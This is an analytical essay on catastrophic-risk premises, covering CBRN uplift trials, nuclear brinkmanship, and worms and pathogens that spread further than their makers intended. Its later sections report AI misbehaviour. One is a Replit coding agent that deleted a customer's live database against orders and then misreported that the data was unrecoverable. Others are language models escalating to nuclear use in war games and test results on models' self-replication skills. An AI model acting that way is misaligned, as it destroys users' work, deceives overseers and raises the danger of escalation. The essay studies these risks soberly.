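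Other results are mixed. Amodei says that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested AI might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a trial in which 527 teams played attackers using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Overall, the uplift was below the researchers' threshold, but for radiological weapons it was slightly above. Biological weapons gave the least cause for concern. In November, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) described a small trial comparing a new model with an existing one. The trial covered only one disease, and its result was not statistically significant.

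If AI help multiplied the success chance in the example by 1.4, the risk over 30 years would rise from 0.7 to 1 per cent. Tripling the success chance would raise the risk to about 2 per cent. Raising the risk to 51 per cent would take a hundredfold increase in the success chance, far more than any of these trials found. But a ratio is a poor measure of how much AI helps someone who had no chance without it. The laboratory trial also used models from mid-2025, and no trial has tested whether AI can help anyone kill all of humanity.

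Forecasts provide another check on the example. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The survey asked for the probability that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, deliberately or by accident, that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3 per cent and fell to 0.2 per cent after the forecasters learned how little AI had helped in the Active Site trial.

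With a success chance of 1 in 100, the example implies a 2.4 per cent chance of extinction every year. That is eight times the higher forecast, even though the forecast also covers accidents and much smaller disasters. If the forecasters are about right, at least one of the example's inputs is much too high for 2028. Even with a success chance of 1 in 10,000, the yearly risk of extinction is about a twelfth of the higher forecast. This also seems high, since covid-19 killed millions of people without coming close to causing extinction.

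But the forecasters disagreed widely. The middle half of their answers ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a 200-fold range. They expected only 11 per cent of novices with AI to succeed if somebody repeated the trial in 2030. When Parry and Williams's team asked them to suppose half the participants succeeded, their median forecast for a large outbreak rose to 1.3 per cent a year. The forecasts are good evidence against the more alarming version of the example for 2028, but much weaker evidence about the rest of the 30 years.

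## Leaders who risk catastrophe to win or to stay in power

Few leaders want everyone dead, but many have risked other people's lives, and their own, to avoid losing a war or office. Premise 3 is that people who want to survive will not accept a serious risk of general destruction, even for a large gain. Nuclear weapons are the best test of this premise so far, because the leaders who controlled them mostly wanted to live and could have destroyed nearly everything they cared about.

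### Threats that leave something to chance

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each wanted the other to fear a nuclear attack. But whichever side started a nuclear war would probably have been destroyed too, so a plain threat to start one was hard to believe. The economist Thomas Schelling worked out how such a threat could still succeed, and he explains it in the chapter "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance" of *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960).

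History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* retells Thomas Schelling's best-known illustration. Two climbers, roped together, are arguing at the edge of a crevasse, and each wants the other to give way. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, because both would die. But one of them can move closer to the edge, where the ground is loose and either might slip. Each step makes a fall more likely without anyone having to decide to fall, and whoever minds the danger more gives way first.

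*Brinkmanship* means deliberately raising a shared risk of disaster to make an opponent give way. A government can do it by putting its forces on alert, or by sending ships to a place where a nervous captain might fire.

Brinkmanship works only against people who want to live. That wish, which premise 3 relies on, therefore also makes taking risks useful for leaders. The premise could still be true if leaders always stopped while the risk was tiny, so it depends on how much risk they accept.

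### Leaders with little left to lose

A leader who is about to lose a war may keep fighting because only an unlikely victory could keep them in office. If the gamble fails, the country suffers a worse defeat, but the leader would have lost office anyway. Political scientists call this *gambling for resurrection*, and George Downs and David Rocke analysed it in a 1994 paper.

Hein Goemans argued in *War and Punishment* (2000) that leaders' decisions in war depend on what they expect to happen to them if they lose. Democratic leaders who lose a war usually lose only their jobs. Harsh dictators can often suppress their opponents and survive a modest defeat. Rulers of regimes in between may face exile, prison or execution after even a modest defeat, and a disastrous defeat would be little worse for them. Goemans used this to explain why Germany's leaders demanded more during the First World War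 as their prospects got worse. In 1917 they gambled on unrestricted submarine warfare, which helped bring the United States into the war.

A simple model shows how much risk such a leader might accept. Suppose keeping power is worth 1 to the leader, losing it is worth 0, and general destruction is worth −*D*. Giving in means certain loss of power, so it is worth 0. A gamble has a chance *w* of keeping power and a risk *r* of general destruction, and otherwise the leader loses power. The gamble is worth *w* − *rD* on average, so it beats giving in if *r* is below *w*/*D*.

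If the gamble has an even chance of saving the leader (*w* = 0.5) and destruction is ten times as bad as keeping power is good (D = 10), the leader will accept any risk below 5 per cent. Ten crises, each with a 5 per cent risk, together carry a 40 per cent chance of general destruction, since 0.95 to the power of ten is about 0.6. The table shows how the result depends on D.

| How bad destruction is (D) | Highest risk the leader accepts | Chance of destruction over ten such crises |
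| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 25% | 94% |
| 10 | 5% | 40% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 0.5% |

Nobody knows the right value of D for any real leader, and leaders don't make this calculation. They may also badly underestimate the risk. But the model shows why a leader's prospects after backing down matter. If the leader in the second row would still have a 40 per cent chance of keeping power after giving in, the gamble would add only ten points to that chance, so the leader would accept a risk of only 1 per cent.

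A leader who expects to die after a defeat will accept a far greater risk of catastrophe. Suppose that 9 of the 10 units of harm in the second row are the leader's own death and 1 is the harm to everyone else. Giving in means execution, which is worth −9. A gamble with a 5 per cent chance of victory is then worth taking as long as the risk of general destruction is below 50 per cent. Because the leader would die even after giving in, only concern for other people counts against the gamble. If the harm to others counted for 91 units instead of 1, the limit would be about half a per cent.

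### Cuba, October 1962

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade and demanded that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, remove them. Kennedy's aide Theodore Sorensen later wrote that the president had put the odds that the Soviets would go to war between one in three and even. Harvard (2007) attributes the same range to historians and gives an estimate of 100 million deaths if war had broken out.

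These odds are too high for the model to explain Kennedy's choice. With a one-in-three risk of destruction, the chance of success can't be more than two-thirds, so the gamble would be worth taking only if destruction were less than twice as bad as success was good. It is hard to believe Kennedy thought so. He may have been giving the odds of any war with the Soviet Union, including one that stopped short of an all-out nuclear exchange. He also feared that giving way over Cuba would lead to a worse confrontation over Berlin. A leader who thinks both choices could end in war will accept more risk than one who thinks giving in would bring safety.

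Kennedy refused the most dangerous option, bombing the missile sites and then invading, though Sorensen recalled that most of the president's advisers had urged it. At reunions after the Cold War, American participants learned that the Soviets had nine tactical nuclear missiles in Cuba for use against an invasion. According to Harvard, Soviet commanders there could fire them without asking Moscow, but documents released since show that Moscow forbade this during the crisis.

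Fidel Castro, the Cuban leader, seems to have accepted more risk than either superpower. In *Fidel Castro's Letter* to Khrushchev, dated 26 October, he expected an American attack within one to three days and thought air strikes more likely than an invasion. If the Americans did invade, he wrote, that would be the moment "to eliminate this danger forever", and he added: "However harsh and terrible the solution, there would be no other." Khrushchev understood this as a proposal for a nuclear first strike. Castro replied that he had not wanted the Soviet Union to be the aggressor and had been writing only about what should follow an invasion.

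Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said that when he asked Castro about this at a conference in 1992, Castro confirmed that he had recommended using nuclear weapons and had known that Cuba would be totally destroyed. Castro resembles the leader in the model who expects to die anyway, since an invading army would probably have killed him and would certainly have ended his revolution. But he didn't control the missiles, and recommending a nuclear war is easier than ordering one.

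The most dangerous decision of the Cuban missile crisis may have belonged to an officer on the Soviet submarine B-59, whom neither leader was thinking about. On the night of 27 October 1962, the submarine, which carried one nuclear torpedo, surfaced with exhausted batteries among American ships and aircraft. The National Security Archive (2022), a research institute in Washington, published a 1997 talk by Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer on board. Arkhipov described aircraft passing 20 to 30 metres overhead, searchlights that blinded the captain, Valentin Savitsky, and more than 300 rounds of cannon fire.

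Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine on the mission, said that Savitsky thought the war had begun. Savitsky ordered an urgent dive and told the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. But a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway, so Savitsky couldn't get below quickly. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking, and calmed him down. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

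The evidence for this account is weaker than its fame suggests. Ketov wasn't on board, and the men on B-59 who confirmed the order had not witnessed the exchange on the conning tower. Arkhipov left out his own part and mentioned a nuclear weapon only when describing a newspaper headline. Still, the witnesses agree on the main danger. Kennedy and Khrushchev both wanted to avoid a nuclear war, but a frightened captain might have started one because he thought it had already begun. This is an example of the risk Schelling described as "something left to chance."

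### Mao's arithmetic

Leaders may also care surprisingly little about the people who would die. In 1957, Mao told a conference of communist parties in Moscow that a nuclear war might kill a third of the world's 2.7 billion people, though he suspected the toll would be higher (Mao 1957, *Excerpt from the Unedited Translation of Mao Zedong’s Speech*). Even if half died, he said, it "would not be that bad", because "the other half will still remain, but imperialism will be destroyed completely". He expected the population to recover within 50 or 100 years.

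Mao's remark is alarming as evidence of what he valued. He was saying that the deaths of 1.35 billion people would be tolerable if the world became socialist, which corresponds to a low value of D. The remark is weaker evidence of what he would have done. China had no nuclear weapons, only "grenades", as he put it, and he was talking about what would happen if the other side started a war. In the same speech he called for fifteen years of peace. He may have mainly wanted to persuade his allies not to fear American bombs. When China tested its first bomb in 1964, it promised never to use nuclear weapons first.

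Premise 1 is true of Mao's war, since socialism needed the other half of humanity to survive. But Mao could not have known how many people would survive, and people who are confident that many will may accept a war that kills everyone.

### Hitler's demolition order

By March 1945 Germany had clearly lost the war. On 19 March Hitler ordered the destruction of all transport, communications, industry and supplies in Germany that the enemy might use. The order, reproduced in *Hitler’s “Scorched Earth” Decree (Nero Decree)* (1945), gives only a military reason, although the same installations kept German civilians fed.

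Speer's reply of 29 March records a different reason. Speer wrote that Hitler had told him on the evening of 18 March that if the war was lost, the nation would be lost too, and that there was no need to consider what people would need for even a primitive existence. By Speer's account, Hitler also said that the nation had proved the weaker and that the future belonged to "the stronger eastern nation". Speer added the qualification "unless I have misunderstood you". He had good reasons to improve his reputation after the war, but he wrote this letter to Hitler himself, who would have known if Speer had invented the conversation.

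*Prof. Dr. Ulrich Schlie on Hitler's "Nero Order" of 19 March 1945* (University of Bonn, 2025) reports that Schlie, a historian, attributes the order partly to Hitler treating his own fate and the German people's as the same. The leaders Goemans describes gamble because victory might still save them. Hitler seems to have gone further, because once he expected to lose, he saw little point in preserving what was left. Even so, he didn't want to kill everyone, and he expected the Soviet peoples, whom he had tried to starve, to inherit the future.

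Speer persuaded Hitler to put him in sole charge of carrying out the order to destroy Germany's infrastructure, then made sure that much of the destruction never happened. The National WWII Museum's *Sealing the Third Reich's Downfall* reports that Hitler realised Speer would almost certainly obstruct him and gave way anyway. It quotes the historian Ian Kershaw, who saw this as the first obvious sign that Hitler's authority was fading. Speer had run an economy that depended on slave labour, but he had a reason to limit the destruction because he expected to live in Germany after the war. Hitler, who killed himself on 30 April, did not. An obedient AI in Speer's job would have had no such reason to delay.

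### Retaliation after everyone in charge is dead

The Soviet Union later built Perimeter, a system for ordering a nuclear attack after the country's leaders had been killed. According to the journalist David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), it began operating in the mid-1980s. Leaders could activate it in a crisis. If the system then detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leaders, a small crew in a deep bunker could send launch orders to the surviving missiles. Hoffman reports that Soviet officials considered a fully automatic version and decided against it.

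Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliating after a nuclear strike had killed the country's leaders, had the sensible purpose of letting them wait to find out whether a warning was false. If they knew that retaliation was certain, they didn't have to fire before the enemy's missiles landed. But the system also separated the decision to kill from any interest in survival, because it would have retaliated when the leaders were dead and retaliation could no longer save anyone in the Soviet Union. The threat was useful only if it never had to be carried out, and the Soviets made it less useful by keeping the system secret from the Americans it was meant to deter.

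The bunker crew were the last people who could have refused to retaliate. Replacing them with an obedient AI would make retaliation more certain, which might deter an attack, but it would also leave nobody to question a false signal.

### Leaders who drew back

Defenders of premise 3 can point out that none of these crises ended in nuclear war. In Connecticut Public's *On The Brink* (2008), the historian Michael Dobbs says that by the end of the Cuban crisis Kennedy and Khrushchev were "pretty much on the same side", because both were trying to end it. Khrushchev agreed to remove his missiles in return for a US promise not to invade Cuba, and Kennedy also secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. In *Letter from Khrushchev to Fidel Castro* (1962), Khrushchev urged Castro not to let anyone provoke him into firing at American planes.

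The Cuban missile crisis is good evidence that leaders who can see a nuclear war coming will try hard to avoid it. It also fits the model, since Kennedy and Khrushchev could both retreat and survive. Khrushchev's colleagues removed him two years later, partly because of Cuba, but they gave him a pension. A ruler who expected to be executed for retreating might not have backed down.

The objection is that we are looking only at crises that ended well. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, calls this survivorship bias and suggests that the norm against using nuclear weapons may be more fragile than it looks, because it may not yet have faced a severe enough crisis. The record is also short. The United States and the Soviet Union or Russia have both had nuclear weapons for 77 years. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 per cent each year, the chance of avoiding one for that long would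 have been 46 per cent. At 5 per cent a year, it would have been about 2 per cent. The record therefore makes very high estimates implausible, but we can't use it to distinguish a safe world from one with a 1 per cent annual risk.

The absence of a nuclear war is real evidence of how likely one was, though weaker than it would be if everybody had been certain to survive. Some people take the objection further and say that the record proves nothing, because nobody would be here to discuss it if there had been one. That would be right if a nuclear war killed everyone, but RAND's researchers thought there would probably be survivors. *One Step from Nuclear War* (Sherwin, 2012) opens with an imaginary history of the "Cuban Missile War", in which more than 200 million North Americans died, along with two to four times as many people in the Soviet Union, eastern Europe and China. Even this history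 assumes that some people survived to write it.

### Accepting the risk in order to build something

The people who built the first atomic bomb also wanted to live. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that its heat might start a chain of nuclear reactions in the air and burn the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe calculated that it couldn't, and the first test went ahead in July 1945. In a 1946 report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller found that the burning region would always lose energy faster than the reactions could replace it, so the fire would go out. But they still recommended further work, because the argument was complicated and the experimental basis for it was poor.

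Arthur Compton, who had led part of the project, told the writer Pearl Buck in 1959 that he would have stopped the work if the chance of disaster had been greater than about three in a million. Bethe later denied there had ever been such a chance. If that was a real limit for Compton, it supports premise 3. In the model, even someone certain that the bomb would succeed would need a D of about 330,000 to set the limit that low.

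However, a small calculated risk is reassuring only if the calculation is right. In 1954 American physicists tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll that exploded with about two and a half times the force they expected. The scientists of 1945 had also taken their risk on behalf of more than two billion people who didn't know about it.

Some leaders of AI companies have publicly accepted much higher odds. Elon Musk said in March 2024, a year after founding an AI company, that the chance of AI ending humanity was perhaps 10 or 20 per cent. The lower figure is more than 30,000 times Compton's limit. Amodei said in September 2025 that there was a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include disasters well short of extinction. Both continued to develop AI, as did their competitors.

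Leaders of companies that build a technology they consider dangerous usually say that somebody else would build it anyway, perhaps less carefully. Suppose a leader thinks the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent if the company stays out of the race and 18 per cent if it joins. Joining seems to save lives, even though the leader would reject an 18 per cent risk if the alternative were zero. If five companies reason this way, the race may exist mainly because each expects the others to take part. They can't all be the most careful company, and competition may make each of them less careful than it planned to be.

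People who give these numbers may not mean them seriously. A dramatic forecast attracts attention, and nobody has a reliable way to calculate the odds. Some of them have also asked governments to regulate AI. And this isn't misuse, because nobody is directing an AI to do harm. But if they mean what they say, they accept a serious risk of general destruction even though they have families and a great deal to live for, which premise 3 says people won't do. A president who believed that a rival was about to gain a decisive military AI could use the same argument.

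### How AI could change a crisis

AI might make brinkmanship more dangerous even if nobody wants a catastrophe. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that current systems could speed up escalation, amplify leaders' blind spots and overwhelm them with information. On the Soviet submarine B-59, a delay on the stairs gave Arkhipov time to see what the Americans were doing. Software that saves a few minutes could remove such a delay.

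Leaders may also ask AI what to do. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Schneider, 2024) reported that all five language models in a simulated international conflict escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. More recent experiments have produced very different rates of nuclear use, probably in part because the researchers designed their games differently.

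Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a player's action with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was an accident.

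Tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use against military forces in a limited area, appeared in 95 per cent of the games. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear threats and attacks. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender.

GPT-5.2 was much more aggressive when a game had a deadline. In games with no explicit deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and lost every game against the other models. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75 per cent. In one game, it acted with restraint for 18 turns and then, facing defeat, ordered a wide nuclear campaign that it described as "strictly limited". The accident rule turned this into all-out nuclear war. Players reached that level three times, and Payne attributes two to accidents and one to a deliberate choice by Gemini.

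This looks like gambling for resurrection, but the models had no lives or families to lose, so their behavior is poor evidence of how much risk a human leader would accept. The stories also changed along with the deadlines, so it is hard to isolate the effect of time pressure.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, found much more restraint. In their game, AI players led two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. In the first version, the players chose their own aims and avoided war, though they carried out nuclear demonstrations. In the second, the researchers gave one side extra tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war. In the third, the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and let players write their own moves instead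 of choosing from a menu, so they can't say which difference from Payne's experiment mattered.

A much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), asked for single decisions instead of playing out a whole crisis. It gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation. It varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of answers, but chose to threaten nuclear force in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model.

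When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same question five times, its advice often varied. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and for 24 per cent, some answers recommended a nuclear option and others a non-nuclear one. Models chose a nuclear threat or attack in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Adding sentences that said the country's survival was in danger and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike increased this rate for three of the eight models, by between 4 and 8 percentage points.

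The models' low rate of nuclear use is encouraging, since an attack is much worse than a threat. But brinkmanship consists largely of threats, and a leader whose AI system recommends one may not know that the same system would have advised restraint a minute later. Human advisers can be reckless too, and in 1962 most of President Kennedy's wanted to bomb Cuba. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so we can't tell whether the models were more reckless than a president's usual advisers.

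Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* that nobody should use war games played by language models to guide military plans or crisis decisions without a safety case that outsiders can audit. That seems right, because the results depend so much on how the games are designed. None of these studies tested the strongest models available in December 2026. The most worrying result for premise 3 comes from League and Dawson's third game, though it rests on very few runs. If a leader tells an obedient AI to win, the leader's own fear of dying will restrain the AI only if the leader thinks to include that concern in the instructions.

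## Weapons and malware that spread further than intended

A leader or a gang that wants to limit the damage from an attack may be unable to. Premise 4 is that the harm done stays close to the harm intended. This is fairly safe to assume about a rifle, which fires where somebody points it, but much less safe for a disease or a *computer worm*, a program that copies itself from one machine to another. Each copy can make more copies long after the person who released the first one has lost track of them.

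### How copying magnifies a mistake

How far an outbreak spreads depends mostly on how many new copies each copy makes on average. If one copy escapes and every copy makes two more, there will be two new copies in the first round, four in the second, and about a million (2^20) in the twentieth. If every copy makes only 0.9 on average, each round is expected to be a tenth smaller than the one before, and the outbreak dies out after an expected total of 10 copies (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ...).

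| New copies from each copy | New copies in round 20, on average |
| --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 1.1 | 7 |
| 1.5 | 3,300 |
| 2 | 1 million |
| 3 | 3.5 billion |

These figures apply to copies that never run out of new targets. Real outbreaks slow down as fewer targets remain, but by then the damage may be enormous.

A weapon that can't copy itself may also do more harm than its makers expect. In 1954, the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll was two and a half times as powerful as physicists had predicted, because they had got part of the bomb's physics wrong. Fallout reached more than 200 Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat outside the official danger zone. One crew member died that September. But their mistake affected only one explosion, since the bomb couldn't copy itself.

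Suppose someone makes an error of the same size about a worm, expecting each copy to produce 0.8 new copies on average when it actually produces 2. Starting from one copy, they expect about five in total but get more than a million within 20 rounds of copying.

Escapes can also die out by chance, which can hide the danger. If each copy makes a random number of new copies, averaging two, about one escape in five will die out by itself. If the average is 1.1, about four in five will. Someone who has seen a few escapes die out may therefore be wrong to expect the next one to do the same.

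### Worms that left their targets

Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm on 2 November 1988 to show how poor computer network security was. He wanted it to spread widely without interfering with anyone's work, so he tried to stop it from copying itself repeatedly onto the same machine, but he badly underestimated how often it would do so. GAO's *Computer Security* (1989), a report by the US Congress's auditors, found that the worm infected up to 6,000 computers within hours and disrupted most of the country's major research centres. GAO told Congress that the network then connected just over 60,000 computers, so the worm may have reached about a tenth of them.

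When Morris saw what was happening, he and a friend sent an anonymous message explaining how to stop the worm. The network was so clogged that the message arrived too late to help. University experts removed the worm from most sites within two days. It took up a lot of staff time but did no permanent damage. GAO thought a few changes to the program could have made the worm far more damaging. Morris had foreseen that the worm would spread, but not how fast, and his wish to limit the harm made almost no difference once he had released it.

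The makers of Stuxnet were much more careful. The United States and Israel reportedly built this worm to damage centrifuges at Natanz, an Iranian uranium plant. The security company Symantec reported more than 100,000 infected computers by the end of September 2010, over 60,000 of them in Iran (MCPmag, *Stuxnet Worm Targets Iran Facilites*, 2011).

Errors and design flaws let Stuxnet spread to computers around the world from one of the five Iranian organisations its makers had infected first, all of which had links to the nuclear programme. The worm kept a log of the computers it had passed through, and *Stuxnet infected Natanz plant via carefully selected targets* (Grooten, 2014) reports that every infection in the log began outside the Natanz plant. This contradicts the common account that the worm escaped from Natanz against its makers' wishes. *Stuxnet's Secret Twin* (Langner, 2013) also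 argues that major elements of the usual story are wrong or incomplete.

Stuxnet's makers wanted it to copy itself, though probably not as widely as it did. They deliberately added self-copying to a later version, according to Langner's *To kill a centrifuge*, and by then they were accepting the risk of discovery. When a programming error exposed the worm in 2010, President Obama considered stopping the operation but decided to speed it up, according to New York Times reporting summarised by ProPublica. Even so, Stuxnet did little damage elsewhere because its makers had limited what each copy could do. It interfered only with equipment set up like that at Natanz, and it had an expiry date in June 2012.

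In June 2017, malware called NotPetya began destroying data on computers in Ukraine, then spread to other countries. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military. The Washington Times (2018) reports that the Kremlin denied responsibility, and that the victims included the American firm FedEx, the Danish shipping company Maersk and Russia's own oil company Rosneft. NotPetya spread partly through a weakness in Microsoft Windows that the US National Security Agency had kept secret for its own use. Somebody leaked the secret, which then contributed to harm that the agency never intended.

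The NotPetya malware cost Maersk alone $300 million, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). The article also says that the security firm ESET placed 80 per cent of the damage in Ukraine, but ESET was probably counting infected computers rather than money, since a few foreign firms had enormous losses. In a statement quoted in Government Executive's *White House Threatens ‘Consequences’ for 2017 Russian Cyberattack* (2018), the White House said the attack cost billions of dollars across Europe, Asia and the Americas and called it "reckless and indiscriminate".

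We don't know how much of this the attackers foresaw. Foreign companies with offices in Ukraine were obvious potential victims, so the attackers probably expected some spread and didn't much care. If they were Russian, even the risk to Russian companies didn't make them careful enough to prevent the spread.

### Malware that uses AI

Malware that uses AI can work out new steps as it runs, whereas Morris's worm, Stuxnet and NotPetya could do only what their programmers had written. In November 2025 Google described several malicious programs that queried a language model while running, in some cases to disguise themselves from security software. Some were still experiments, but Russian military hackers had used one against Ukraine. In the same month Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations, with the model doing 80 to 90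 per cent of the work. Only a few of the attacks succeeded, and the model sometimes produced false findings.

In both reports the AI mostly did what the attackers wanted, so the reports are better evidence about the speed of attacks than about premise 4. Cases where AI agents exceed their instructions are more direct evidence about that premise. In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's live database after he had told it to change nothing, then wrongly told him that he couldn't recover the data. The customer meant no harm, and in the British AISI test of August 2026 nobody had specifically prompted the behaviour the researchers saw.

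The Replit agent's mistake affected one customer's database. An agent that could also copy itself might be much harder to stop. In December 2025, AISI said that models passed 60 per cent of its tests of the skills they would need to copy themselves, up from 5 per cent two years earlier. It still thought a real attempt was unlikely to succeed, but models have improved a great deal since then.

An ordinary worm makes fewer copies as people repair the weakness it exploits. If an AI-driven worm could find another weakness each time, each copy might again produce more than one new copy on average. Defenders can use AI too, and may repair many weaknesses before any worm finds them.

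A reliably obedient AI could even help a careful attacker limit the damage. It could follow an order to leave hospitals alone or to stop after a week, and every copy could carry the same order. NotPetya's attackers had no way to explain to their program what a hospital was. But such an order works only if the attacker thinks to give it and the copies still follow it after losing contact with the attacker. AI agents do not always obey, as when Replit's agent ignored a customer's order.

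### Two rabbits on a French estate

In June 1952 Paul-Félix Armand-Delille, a retired French doctor and bacteriologist, infected two rabbits with the disease myxomatosis to clear the wild rabbits from his walled estate at Maillebois, west of Paris. He had read how well the disease worked in Australia, but he thought his walls would contain it. About 98 per cent of the estate's rabbits died within six weeks. By October the disease had reached a rabbit 50 kilometres away, and within a year or so it had struck an estimated 45 per cent of the wild rabbits in France.

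Myxomatosis then spread across western Europe. *Myxomatosis in 1950s Britain* (2008) reports that it reached Britain in 1953 and killed tens of millions of rabbits, from Kent to Shetland. Many farmers were delighted to be rid of a pest, but consumers lost a cheap meat and hatters a source of fur. A French court fined Armand-Delille 5,000 francs, and a former forestry official later gave him a gold medal.

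Armand-Delille did not foresee the spread, although the news from Australia should have warned him. The Australian scientists had been surprised too. *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses* (Kerr, Liu and colleagues, 2015) recounts that when they tried the virus at five sites in 1950, it spread poorly and seemed to die out. Earlier trials had also suggested that it was of little use for controlling rabbits. In December it reappeared and spread over much of south-eastern Australia. Mosquitoes carry the disease, so when they became common, each sick rabbit probably began to infect more than one other on average. A trial held when mosquitoes were scarce could not have revealed this.

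Myxoma virus is still changing. *Outbreak of an Emerging Recombinant of Myxoma Virus ha‐MYXV* reports that a form adapted to hares, which the virus had rarely infected before, appeared in Spain in 2018 and has since caused an outbreak in Austria.

### The flu of 1977

A type of influenza that had disappeared in 1957 reappeared in north-eastern China in May 1977, and soon afterwards in the Soviet Union. From there it spread around the world. Its genes were almost identical to those of strains from about 1950. A flu virus that had been infecting people since then would have changed much more, so most researchers think somebody had kept it in a freezer.

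The origin of the virus is still disputed. Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, suspect vaccine research, because many samples had a trait typical of weakened vaccine strains. *The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences* considers a laboratory accident or an escape from a live-vaccine trial most likely. Chinese and Soviet virologists rejected the idea of an accident. In 2006 a group of researchers suggested that migrating birds had brought the virus from Siberian lakes, but in 2008 critics showed that the virus in the lake samples had come from a laboratory. The 2024 review *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* describes the laboratory theories as unconfirmed.

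If the virus did come from a vaccine trial, the people responsible were trying to prevent flu. According to *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment*, experts at a World Health Organization meeting in April 1976 had already urged extreme caution about live vaccines made from a related strain, because the vaccine virus might spread. Most of the people who caught the virus were young, and their illness was mild. The deaths were largely among older people, and estimates of the total vary widely.

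Dhawan and colleagues list 70 laboratory escapes between 1901 and 2024, of which 56 led to cases in the community and 29 to deaths. Of the seven they studied closely, only the 1977 flu spread around the world. This suggests that escapes are fairly common but rarely spread worldwide, though the list is missing small escapes that nobody noticed or admitted.

### Whether fear of blowback restrains states

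*Blowback* is harm that a weapon does to the side that used it. Defenders of premise 4 can reply that governments have mostly avoided contagious weapons because they understand this danger. Some evidence supports this. When President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, its stockpile consisted mainly of diseases that rarely pass from person to person. Other countries had a warning from 1942, when the Japanese army spread disease in eastern China and thousands of its own soldiers reportedly fell ill.

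The Soviet smallpox programme is the strongest evidence on the other side. Smallpox spreads from person to person and killed about three in ten of the unvaccinated people who caught it. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet weapons programme who moved to the United States in 1992, said that the Soviet Union had kept tonnes of the virus ready for war. Outsiders have not been able to confirm all of his claims. *Bioterrorism as a public health threat* reports that a Russian weapons expert told American scientists in 1994 that smallpox was first on Russia's list of the agents most likely to be used. The list only weakly supports Alibek's account, since people planning a defence would also make one.

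Soviet citizens may have been the first victims of their country's biological weapons programme. In 1971 smallpox infected ten people in the port of Aralsk and killed three. A former Soviet deputy health minister said 30 years later that a weapons test on an island had caused the outbreak, though others think it was natural. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk after workers removed a clogged filter and did not replace it. Soviet reports listed 96 cases and 66 deaths. Most victims lived or worked within four kilometres of the plant, and the outbreak ended by itself because anthrax rarely spreads between people.

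The Soviet weapons programme continued after both outbreaks. Fear of blowback may have helped keep the Soviet Union from using smallpox, but the country still produced the virus, which can escape from storage.

### Believing that one's own side is safe

People fear blowback less if they think they are protected. The Soviet Union knew that its smallpox vaccine worked, because compulsory vaccination had rid the country of the disease by 1936, according to *40 Years without Smallpox*. It also reportedly intended its smallpox weapon for cities on another continent. Soviet planners could therefore believe that an epidemic would stay far away, or that they could stop it if it reached their own country.

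Armies may be protected from a disease when civilians aren't. *A Historical Review of Military Medical Strategies for Fighting Infectious Diseases* explains that some countries kept vaccinating their soldiers against smallpox after the World Health Organization declared it eradicated in 1980 and recommended that countries stop vaccinating. They did so for defence, but a government considering an attack might take the same step.

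Vaccinating only soldiers would do little to protect the rest of the country. If each case of a disease causes five more in a population with no immunity, over 80 per cent of people must be immune before each case causes fewer than one. Foreign governments would probably notice a vaccination campaign that large. An attacker who wanted surprise might therefore vaccinate only the army and the leadership, and the leaders might then feel safe enough to attack even though most of their own people were in danger.

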